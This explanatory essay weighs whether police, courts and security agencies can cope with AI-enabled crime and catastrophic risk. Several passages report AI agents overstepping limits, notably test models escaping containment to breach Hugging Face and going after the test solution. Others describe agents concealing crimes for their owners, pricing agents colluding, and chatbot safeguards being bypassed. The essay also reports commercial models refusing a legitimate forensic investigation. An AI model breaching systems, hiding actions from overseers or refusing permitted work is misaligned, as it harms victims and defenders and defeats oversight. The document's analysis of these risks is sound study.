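# Can police, courts and security institutions cope with AI-enabled threats of new kinds and scale?

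## How police, courts and security agencies prevent harm, and what AI changes

States use police, courts and security agencies to limit crime and violence. Police patrol and investigate, prosecutors bring charges, courts decide what happened and impose penalties or order compensation, and intelligence agencies watch for attacks by terrorists and foreign states. Most of this work starts after somebody has done harm, and it deals with harms that a legislature has already written into law.

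Artificial intelligence (AI) affects that arrangement in two ways. It gives people who intend harm cheaper and better tools, and during 2026 AI systems under test broke into outside organisations' computers, which the systems' developers had not intended. The term "AI-enabled threat" covers both harm that people commit with AI's help and harm that AI systems cause by their own actions. Criminologists, lawyers and security officials disagree about whether institutions designed around human offenders can cope with such threats if these are very numerous, fast or varied, or of a kind nobody has yet imagined.

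### How institutions hold harm down

The most familiar method is deterrence, which means preventing an act by making the expected penalty outweigh the expected gain. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, summarised a large body of research in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016). It found that the chance of being caught matters far more than the size of the penalty. Offenders know little about the sentences for particular crimes, so a harsher statute changes their behaviour less than the sight of a police officer does. Lengthening sentences that are already long adds very little. Deterrence therefore depends on enforcement capacity, the number of cases that police, prosecutors and courts can complete in a given period. If offences multiply and capacity does not grow, each offender faces a smaller risk of punishment.

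Prison also prevents crime physically, because a person in a cell cannot rob a shop. According to the NIJ, about 2 to 5 per cent of offenders commit half or more of all crimes. Locking them up early in their criminal careers should prevent many crimes, but nobody has found a reliable way to identify them in time. Even the most active offenders commit far fewer crimes after about the age of 35.

Police and intelligence agencies can also intervene while an offence is being prepared or committed, by infiltrating groups, seizing equipment and closing down markets. *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), a cybercrime assessment by Europol, the European Union's police agency, describes how forces from five countries shut down Archetyp Market in June 2025. The online drugs marketplace had more than 600,000 users, and its administrator was arrested in Barcelona. A new marketplace called BlackOps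 opened the next month with about 42,000 listings, and by the end of November it had about 64,000. The operation stopped Archetyp's operators, but much of the trade seems to have moved to BlackOps.

Licensing is a before-the-event control, a rule that prohibits an activity or requires permission for it in advance, whereas after-the-event controls impose penalties and damages once harm is done. A bank needs a licence, and a regulator can withdraw it if the bank helps criminals to move money. The threat of losing its licence turns the bank into a gatekeeper, a private service that offenders need and that can refuse or report them. Telecoms firms, cloud providers and AI companies are in a similar position, but their duties are often weaker. Europol complains that large online platforms face no penalty comparable to losing a banking licence when they fail to report fraudulent advertising, even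 though EU law allows fines of up to 6 per cent of a platform's worldwide turnover.

Potential victims do much of the work of preventing harm themselves, using locks, alarms, passwords and security staff. EU rules now push payment firms to ask customers for a second proof of identity. This extra check blocked one method of fraud, so offenders turned to phishing, in which they trick people into handing over passwords and codes. Europol attributes the current wave of phishing directly to the change.

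Courts limit what police and security agencies can do. Under the legality principle, a court may not punish anyone for an act that was not a crime when the person did it. This rule protects citizens against arbitrary punishment, but it also means that the first person to find a new way of doing harm may go free. Courts also require attribution, which means that someone has to establish who was behind an act, to the standard the court requires.

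### What these methods take for granted

Police, courts and security agencies suit a world in which offenders are few compared with the people watching for them. The offenders are human beings whom police can locate and who have liberty, money and a reputation to lose. Offences take effort. A burglar can be in only one house at a time, and a large fraud needs accomplices, who may talk. Most harms are of a known kind, so a statute and a police unit already exist for them. Victims, or at least society, survive the harm well enough for a court to put something right afterwards.

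Online crime had made several of these assumptions less reliable before AI agents arrived. Criminals route their traffic through hijacked household devices in other countries and rent servers from hosting companies that ignore court requests. By the time investigators ask a provider for data, the provider has often deleted it. Europol uses the term "velocity gap" for the growing difference in speed between cybercriminals and police.

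AI agents make it even harder for police and courts to prevent harm. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software, accounts or machines with little human direction. It cannot be imprisoned, and seizing one computer does not stop copies running elsewhere. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, whose parameters are published so that anyone can run and alter it, even the model's developer cannot switch the agent off.

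### Scale, speed, variety and novelty

Four properties of AI-enabled threats bear on these assumptions, and they do not always come together.

A handful of people can reach a very large number of victims. In October 2025 police from Austria, Estonia, Latvia and Finland arrested seven Latvian nationals who ran a "SIM farm", a bank of devices that hold mobile phone cards. Europol counts at least 1,200 devices and 40,000 cards, which the group's customers used to open more than 49 million online accounts. The hardware was mostly ordinary, and Europol does not attribute the farm's reach to AI. AI helps with the conversations that follow. Fraud centres now use voice bots to screen potential victims in bulk, so that human callers talk only to the promising ones.

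The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) used to receive a few thousand complaints a month and now averages a few thousand a day. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) reports that IC3 received more than a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses had a connection with AI, or about 2 per cent of complaints and 4 per cent of losses. SecureWorld treats the AI figure as a minimum, which seems right, since victims often cannot tell whether a voice or a letter was synthetic. Still, most of the cases police face today do not involve AI. The way police forces work is poorly matched to crime on a large scale. According to Axios' *AI is reinventing crime and cops aren't ready*, one crime can now hit millions of people, while local forces train and budget for one case at a time.

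Speed matters because investigations, warrants and trials take time. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered the business systems of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, 2026). This was a test, not a crime, and *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside security testing. The agents got in through third-party software for sales, personnel and IT, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages.

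Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated what the findings meant for national security and had not disclosed all of its testing. It confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of systems, but said they never reached customers' conversations, source code or the trained parameters of its models. Cathedral answered that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) also reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral first spent days on failed attempts against Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12 hours cover only the route that worked. Anthropic's monitoring caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. The case is therefore weaker evidence that victims are helpless than the headlines suggest, but it does suggest that attack and defence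 can both be over before police could start an inquiry.

Variety is the number of different forms that harm takes at one time. A rule, spam filter or specialist unit that deals well with one form may miss another. Customers of the Latvian SIM farm used the same service for online fraud, extortion, migrant smuggling and distributing child abuse material. Different investigators usually handle these offences, under different laws. Generative AI also increases variety within each offence, because a fraudster can use it to write each target a different story in their own language at almost no cost.

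Novelty is the hardest of the four to plan for. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and carried out the whole intrusion. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for an internal test of hacking ability, and the models got out of the closed environment meant to hold them and went after the solution to the test. On that account, no person planned the break-in or stood to gain money or secrets from it, so an investigator who began by looking for someone with a motive would not have got far.

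### What agents can do, and where the harm comes from

The Hugging Face case also shows roughly what AI agents can do in late 2026. They can find a flaw that a software maker does not know about, use it to enter a network, collect passwords and keys, and move from one system to the next, taking tens of thousands of separate actions over a weekend. Security researchers usually tell the software maker about a flaw before publishing it, to allow time for a repair, and they have shortened that interval in response. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut it from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws because AI is helping to find them.

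Less skilled offenders stand to gain most from this. In late 2025, Anthropic warned that agents could do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers and that groups with little experience or money might now mount large attacks (quoted in Smith, 2025). It had just found Chinese state-sponsored hackers using its coding tool against roughly 30 organisations. Ordinary criminals were less advanced in 2026, when Europol reported that they used AI mainly for coding help and call-centre scripts, often through public chatbots whose safeguards they had bypassed. Europol described autonomous agents as a driver of crime that was still in development.

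Defenders have the same tools, but the safeguards on some models can block their work. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's material from an attacker's, so it had to use an open-weight model.

The most common of three distinct sources of harm is human misuse, in which someone uses an AI system to commit a crime. The criminologist Gian Maria Campedelli (2025) points out in *A Criminology of Machines* that responsibility is comparatively easy to trace in these cases, because the system does what its designer or user wanted. The difficulty is in catching the person responsible.

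AI systems can also cause harm on their own, as at Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Campedelli doubts that theories of crime will apply to such cases, because they explain how people learn to offend from those around them, and software has no guilt or empathy to restrain it. He is also sceptical that police resources built for cybercrime will be enough. His argument is largely theoretical, and he offers it as a research programme, but the 2026 incidents give it practical importance.

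Smaller harms can also interact. Several trading or pricing agents, each doing what its owner asked, can end up keeping prices high without any agreement between the owners. Campedelli cites experiments in which pricing agents did this, and notes that such conduct can distort a market without clearly breaking a law. He compares the wider danger to cascading failures in power grids and financial systems, where one fault sets off the next. Some writers regard such chains as a route to catastrophe. A police force organised around offenders and victims has no obvious case to open when harm arises in these ways.

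### Three views, four questions

There are three views on whether existing institutions can cope with AI-enabled threats. The first is that they can adapt, because most AI-enabled harm is familiar crime committed with better tools, much of the necessary law is already in force, and police, regulators and firms can adopt AI as readily as offenders do.

Another camp thinks punishment is the wrong response to harms that may be too fast to interrupt or too large to repair. It wants earlier control, through the design of AI systems, through licensing or, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued for some extreme cases, through a state's power to intercept acts before anyone completes them. A third camp sees stronger enforcement as the greater danger, because surveillance and emergency powers can outlast the threat that justified them, and a later government can turn them on its own citizens.

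Part of this quarrel is about values, such as how much privacy a given amount of safety is worth. A good part, though, turns on four matters of fact:

- Can enforcement capacity grow as fast as offending, once a single person can run thousands of attempts at once?
- Can law reach acts that nobody foresaw, when the legality principle forbids courts to punish them retroactively?
- Can courts establish what happened and find someone responsible, when the act was an agent's or came out of the dealings of several agents?
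- Do institutions notice unfamiliar dangers and reform in time, or only after a disaster has forced them to?

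## The case that existing institutions can adapt

Optimists point out that cars, electricity and the internet all brought new dangers, which governments, firms and the public learned to limit over time. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, argue that AI will follow the same course. They make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

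"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic new policies or scientific breakthroughs. "Normal" does not mean minor here, since the paper counts electricity as a normal technology too. If this is right, police, courts and regulators need better equipment and some reform, but they do not need to be replaced.

### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four steps by which AI research changes society. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms decide to use the products, and the use spreads until organisations, habits and laws change around it. Each step can only happen so fast, so society changes gradually even when research advances suddenly.

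Their main historical example is the electric factory. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely showed in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Early figures for AI fit the same pattern. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

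Slow diffusion would give regulators time to see a harm while it is still small. The essay's best example is the self-driving car. American regulators set standards, gathered evidence and kept the power to revoke licences. Cruise, one of the more aggressive companies, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Narayanan and Kapoor believe Cruise's safety record was a large part of the reason. They admit that regulators were slow to act on social media. It is fairly easy to show that a product failed when a car hits someone, but researchers still dispute which harms come from the algorithms that choose what people see online.

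The argument about pace has a serious weakness, which Narayanan and Kapoor have since acknowledged. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they write that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Police forces need procurement rounds and staff training, while a fraudster needs neither, so slow diffusion could even count against the optimistic view. When Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour, including reoffending, they found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. If police take up new tools that slowly and offenders do not, the gap between them will widen.

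### The pace of AI in 2026

AI's abilities have grown very quickly since the essay appeared. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #196*. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect effects on society to be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly. The proof is consistent with that view, since a result in number theory does not change how a hospital or a police station works.

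Narayanan and Kapoor do name one development that would trouble them, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. In the guide they judged the field to be nowhere close to it, though they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if it happens. The tone had shifted a little by July 2026, when Narayanan (2026) wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs, and that people should take the possibility seriously. *At a glance*, a list of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, describes an August 2026 piece as early evidence from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

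The break-in at Hugging Face challenges their argument more than the mathematics does. According to the guide, the benefits and risks of AI generally arise when companies deploy it, not when they develop it, but this break-in began in an internal test. The 2025 essay also argued that a badly behaved system would fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. Here, the test itself caused the harm. The test ran with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence about products on sale, but it shows that AI can cause harm before it goes through the slow process of adoption.

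### Defenders have the same tools

Apart from the argument about pace, the case that institutions can cope with AI-enabled crime depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, which security specialists call the offence-defence balance. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to gain more in many fields, provided that governments and firms give them the tools.

They begin by explaining why AI companies cannot solve the problem alone. Suppose a criminal wants to trick an employee into giving up a password. He collects details from social media, picks a target, has an AI model write a persuasive email and then uses the stolen password. None of these tasks is harmful on its own, and the model that writes the email has no information that would distinguish fraud from marketing. A model that refused every such request would be useless to honest customers. The better defences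 therefore act later in the attack, through email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training. Engineers developed these against human attackers, and they work in much the same way whether a person or an AI model wrote the message.

Defenders can also search their own systems for flaws before an attacker does. Programmers have long used fuzzers, tools that feed software large amounts of unusual input until something breaks. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that these tools found flaws on a scale no human could match, and that anyone could download them. Defenders still gained more from them, because they had money to spend on them and deeper access to the software under test. Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim that such transitions are painless. Attackers had the advantage for a time in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping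 sites and search engines. This time, Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies to be at real risk.

An older counterargument is that the economics of security favour the attacker in every field except cryptography. Wei Dai, the programmer who created the Crypto++ encryption library, made it in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. He observed that malicious software still got past the newest operating systems, and that even programs written for security, such as OpenSSH, had contained holes.

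Both sides may be right about different victims. A large software company such as Google can fix a flaw it finds in its own product before anyone else knows about it. A rural hospital depends on that company for the fix and on its own overworked staff to install it. Until they do, an attacker can study the released fix to learn where the flaw was. So the balance between attack and defence probably favours Google and works against the hospital, even though both can buy the same AI tools.

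Narayanan and Kapoor also warned in 2025 that if developers made models useless for finding security flaws, defenders would lose a tool that determined attackers could build for themselves. Hugging Face's experience supports this, since it had trouble with commercial models that refused to help its investigation.

### Preparing for harm that nobody predicted

Narayanan and Kapoor propose dealing with new kinds of threat through resilience, a concept they take from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens. In its simplest form, it means a system's capacity to deal with harm. Governments can also try to analyse a technology's risks beforehand, hold it back as a precaution, or make its makers pay for damage. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the first two will work well for AI, because nobody can establish the risks before people start using it. They think liability is somewhat better, but the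 cause of the damage is often uncertain. Resilience involves acting early to limit harm whatever its source, for example by building warning systems, requiring firms to report incidents and protecting whistleblowers. A hospital with backup power can keep operating after a cyberattack on the grid, even if its managers did not predict who would attack or how.

The rival policy is nonproliferation, which tries to limit the number of people who can obtain powerful AI. This was at least partly enforceable for nuclear weapons because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no such bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can give defenders some time but cannot replace other defences. If a country relies on restrictions alone, one cheaper training method could leave it exposed.

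Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asks in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal at all. By their account, he accepts much of what they say about jobs but not about safety. AI systems develop abilities that their makers did not expect, and Thompson thinks this could justify governments in stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that the risks are real, but they object that such powers restrict firms that have not themselves caused the harm, and that governments would need ever more of these powers as the technology spread.

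In their reply, they concede that resilience needs legislatures to provide money, agencies to work together, and someone to pass warnings quickly to thousands of schools, hospitals and small firms, and that the US federal government is not known for being good at this. They blame decades of accumulating procedures and opportunities to block decisions. By May 2026, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that people on both sides of the AI debate support, such as independent audits.

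That is a large concession in an argument that institutions can cope, and by November the position had become even more demanding. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say that institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They now argue that institutions can adapt if people change them. Whether people usually do so in time is a historical question.

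### Avoid, defend and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for working out how society could adapt to a particular threat. It divides the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops an AI capability, it becomes available to users, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Controls on AI models act on the first two steps. Adaptation takes the technology as given and acts on the other three, by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm or remedying its effects.

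Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages written for particular people. The criminal uses a general-purpose AI model to automatically write messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when one of the messages works and he gets into the company's files. He then sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and people may die as a result.

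The company can make the attack less likely by making the names and contact details of its staff harder to find, and the state can do so by threatening the criminal with punishment. Courts impose punishment after the attack, but Bernardi and colleagues place it at this early stage because it prevents harm only if the criminal thinks about it before acting.

If he sends the messages anyway, the company can still stop them from working. It can train its staff, install software that flags suspicious emails, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval. If all this fails, false documents planted among the real ones still make the stolen material less reliable. Blueprints are also of limited use without people who know how to build the weapon, so the government can try to keep employees with that knowledge from working for the buyer.

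Police and courts appear only once in this list, in the threat of punishment. Almost everything else falls to the company, its software suppliers and other parts of government. Most of these measures can also handle volumes that would overwhelm prosecutors. An email filter, for example, can check a million messages almost as easily as a thousand. The strongest version of the optimistic view therefore relies fairly little on criminal justice, and it matters less whether police can investigate every attempt if most attempts fail.

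The framework is an aid to thinking, not evidence that adaptation will succeed. Bernardi and colleagues say they make no claims about the merits of the measures they list. They also warn that AI may create problems faster than society can put solutions in place, which would be especially serious where the damage is permanent. Governments have been slow to respond before, taking decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

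### Giving the police AI of their own

Another argument is that police and courts can remain central because the state can use powerful AI to catch criminals who have it. The machine-learning researcher Rohin Shah defended this idea in an online exchange with the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe some years before the incidents of 2026.

One proposal is to build AI systems that refuse to break the law. Shah doubted this was worth the effort. He argued that nobody can write down a definition of lawbreaking that a computer could apply, and that an AI system able to learn what the law means could just as well learn what its user wants. O'Keefe replied that some users would want illegal things, and that society should not have to rely on owners to keep their AI agents within the law, especially if the agents are good at hiding what they do.

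Shah answered that this was a reason to enforce the law on AI systems and their owners, which can be done without programming the law into the systems. His argument assumes that researchers have solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people in charge of it intend. If they can align AI to any task, they can align it to police work. The police and courts could then have systems as capable as the criminals', and owners would be held responsible for whatever their AI agents did.

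O'Keefe thought this underestimated how well AI agents could conceal what they do. An agent loyal to its owner will come across illegal ways of helping him, and it will probably be able to hide its actions and motives better than a person could. The owner then does best to supervise the agent as little as possible and quietly let it break the law, since he is unlikely to be caught. Shah replied that AI would improve detection as well. Police AI systems could examine actions and infer motives better than human detectives do, and this would be easier with AI agents than with people because engineers could make agents more transparent and the law could give them fewer rights.

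O'Keefe also argued that a human employee can be punished personally for breaking the law for an employer, which gives her a reason to refuse that an AI agent lacks. If only the owner is liable, a loyal agent has every reason to cover up for him. O'Keefe added that police AI would have to judge whether an agent's action was legal. If engineers can build that ability for the police, they could build it into the agents and avoid a race between agents hiding crimes and police detecting them. Shah agreed that this would be better if it covered every agent, but he doubted that it could, since an employer whose chauffeur refuses to speed can hire another.

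The chauffeur example seems right, and it means that some enforcement is needed even if most AI agents obey the law. Whether enforcement would be enough depends on whether AI improves detection faster than concealment, and neither man had evidence on that.

Another participant asked whether humans could check extremely fast systems quickly enough, and whether the police's own AI would also need to be aligned. Shah agreed that it would. He wrote that enforcement does not help much if alignment remains unsolved, because the police cannot rely on their AI to catch the criminals' AI.

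Part of his argument holds without that assumption. A court can still hold a company liable for damage that its agent caused, even if the company did not understand what the agent was doing. Police can still give AI limited jobs and check the results, much as Hugging Face did in its investigation. Narayanan and Kapoor list ways to control AI systems without fully trusting them. An operator can give an agent access only to what its task requires, install automatic cut-offs, or use simpler, more reliable systems to monitor more capable ones. They write in the guide that control without alignment does not even seem particularly hard, which looks too confident after the Hugging Face break-in.

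The police would no longer be on equal terms with the offender. An offender may not care whether his AI agents make mistakes or harm bystanders, so he can let them run unsupervised. A police force has to check what its systems do before anyone is arrested or loses access to a bank account, so its investigations would move only as fast as the people doing the checking.

### Soldiers as a better comparison than criminals

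Dai's LessWrong post also drew out an objection to relying on law at all. The post answered Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar who thought that computer security was the only useful way to approach dangerous AI. In the comments, Szabo added law as the other important subject. He argued that no philosophy invented from scratch could compete with law, which millions of people have developed over more than a thousand years and which is applied every day to real people with conflicting values.

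A lawyer in the discussion was unimpressed, because individual police officers and officials carry out the law and legislators can rewrite it. Another commenter made the more important criticism that it is easier to restrain the weak than the strong. Courts can control a burglar because the state is far more powerful than he is. The financial industry is stronger and often outmanoeuvres its regulators. The commenter thought civilian control of the armed forces was a better comparison for powerful AI, since soldiers could overpower the government that commands them. Developed countries have fewer coups than they once did, but the commenter thought changes in ideology and technology explain this better than law does.

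The commenter offered no data on coups, and the comparison does not fit most AI-enabled threats, since a fraud gang with voice bots is still far weaker than a state. The comparison fits much better if the police come to depend on AI systems whose work they cannot check. Those systems would then have the army's role, as the force on which every other kind of enforcement relies. Nobody could use the police to restrain them, and a law requiring them to obey would be hard to enforce. Shah's argument therefore depends heavily on his assumption that the police can trust their own AI.

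### What would have to be true

For fraud and ordinary hacking, the optimistic view holds only if defensive tools reach hospitals, schools and local police forces, as well as technology companies, in the few months before open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones. Governments would have to pay for much of this, because the victims most at risk often have the least money. Kapoor and Narayanan's own account of American government gives reason to doubt that this will happen quickly, although many of the measures are cheap and familiar.

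Resilience also depends on most harms being small enough to survive and repair. A bank can refund a stolen payment, and a company can rebuild its network from backups. Resilience helps much less against an attack that kills a great many people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an attacker planning a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can guard these whether or not AI is involved. That argument is good as long as AI mainly supplies information, but it gets weaker if AI agents can also arrange the purchases and guide the laboratory work.

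The case that existing institutions can adapt depends on three conditions. For most AI agents, there must be someone who can be held accountable and whom the state can find. AI must improve without a sudden jump that outpaces every institution at once. The police must also have AI they can trust, or at least check. The last two conditions are the least certain, because they depend on technical problems that no police force or court can solve.

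## The case that punishment after the event is the wrong tool

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works for harms that people can survive and repair, but advocates of earlier control start from harms too severe for that. They can accept that police and courts cope tolerably well with burglary, and that more money would help. But they argue that punishment after the event would fail against some threats at any level of funding, because courts cannot effectively punish an offender who is dead, bankrupt or impossible to find.

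### When a penalty does not deter

Economists described part of this problem long before AI agents existed. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compared two ways to control the risk of accidents: liability for harm done and safety regulation in advance. Liability has an advantage when the people running an activity understand its risks better than officials do, while regulation has one when those people could not pay for all the harm they might cause or would probably never be sued. Liability also tends to cost less to administer, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, while inspectors have to check everyone.

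Suppose a company worth $10 million runs a process with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $10 million a year. The company can lose only the $10 million it has, so its expected loss from lawsuits is $100,000 a year, or $50,000 if there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody traces the damage to it. Owners who think only about money will spend no more than this expected loss on safety. Better investigators could raise that loss from $50,000 to $100,000, but courts could not raise it further.

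The threat of prison can deter some people whom financial penalties cannot, since a bankrupt director can still be jailed. It does not deter attackers who expect to die or do not care what happens to them.

Liability can still be useful alongside regulation. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that neither is necessarily better and that it is generally best to use both, because regulators lack perfect information and liability gives weak incentives when people escape lawsuits or cannot pay. AI seems to need both, because developers know far more about their models than regulators do, and a model could cause more damage than its developer could pay for.

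### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, takes the argument to its extreme. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

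Bostrom's main thought experiment, "easy nukes", starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could have made a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too. Governments might have closed physics departments and then, after a few cities had been destroyed, tried to confiscate all glass. Police would have raided homes and perhaps executed people on the spot for possessing banned materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, society splits into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

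The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three parts:

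- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

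Bostrom's "easy nukes", which could be made from things as simple as a battery and some glass, are an example of a Type-1 vulnerability. Mass destruction becomes so easy that it could be caused by the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. Bostrom also imagines a biological agent that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions. He thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years after such an agent was discovered. Deterrence would fail in these cases even if the police were certain to catch every attacker.

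Punishment fails for other reasons in Bostrom's other types. In Type-2a, powerful actors have an incentive to cause the destruction themselves. If missile submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War, for instance, each superpower might have gained by striking first, and no court could have restrained either one. Type-0 is an accident, so there is nobody to punish. Bostrom's real example is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Scientists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. A similar error with a more dangerous technology could end civilisation before anybody knew of the risk.

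In Type-2b cases, by contrast, a great many people each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as in a much more severe version of global warming. Bostrom accepts that penalties after the event could work here, because dangerous emissions take time to build up and it matters little if a few polluters escape. The harder task is getting enough states to adopt the rules.

### Why stopping most attacks is not enough

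A numerical example shows how a Type-1 vulnerability differs from ordinary crime. Suppose one million people have the means to carry out a catastrophic attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying in a given year. On average, there will be ten attempts a year. If the police stop a share *s* of them, an average of 10 × (1 − *s*) will succeed. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 1 − e^(−10 × (1 − *s*)).

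| Share of attempts stopped | Average number of successes a year | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 63% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 1% |

A police force that stopped 90 per cent of frauds would be very successful, because losses would fall by roughly nine-tenths. But if attackers made an average of ten attempts a year to use a weapon that can devastate a country, stopping 90 per cent of them would leave a 63 per cent chance of disaster every year. Even stopping 99.9 per cent would leave a risk of about 9.5 per cent over a decade. Harsher penalties would help only a little. If they deterred half the attackers and the police stopped 90 per cent of the remaining attempts, the yearly risk would still be 39 per cent.

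All of these inputs are invented, including the million people, the rate at which they try and the assumption of independence. Bostrom roughly estimates that more than one person in a million plausibly belongs to the undeterrable residual, but this is a share of the population, not a yearly rate of attempts. If the yearly rate were one in a million, stopping 99 per cent of attempts would cut the risk to 1 per cent. If AI gave ten million people the means and the rate originally assumed still held, police would have to stop 99.99 per cent.

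The calculation also assumes that every attempt the police miss will succeed. If nine out of ten attackers would fail anyway, through incompetence or lack of materials, that prevents as many attacks as a police force that stops 90 per cent of attempts. Whether AI reduces the practical obstacles to building a biological weapon may therefore matter more than anything the police do.

### Bostrom's remedy

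Bostrom considers several other options and finds them inadequate. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would have to work on almost everyone, and he guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Guarding materials works when an attack needs something scarce, such as plutonium, but not when it needs only common items such as glass and batteries. That leaves extremely effective preventive policing for individuals and strong global governance for states.

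To show what such policing could look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI examines the sound and pictures in real time and passes anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a police unit or drone. He estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the whole world could be under constant watch for less than 1 per cent of global output. He chose the Orwellian names deliberately, to remind readers of the other ways a government could use the system.

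Such a system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. Bostrom therefore suggests that states could develop the capacity in advance and leave it mostly unused, though he admits that this too would raise the risk of oppression. He also lists milder steps for particular dangers, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine.

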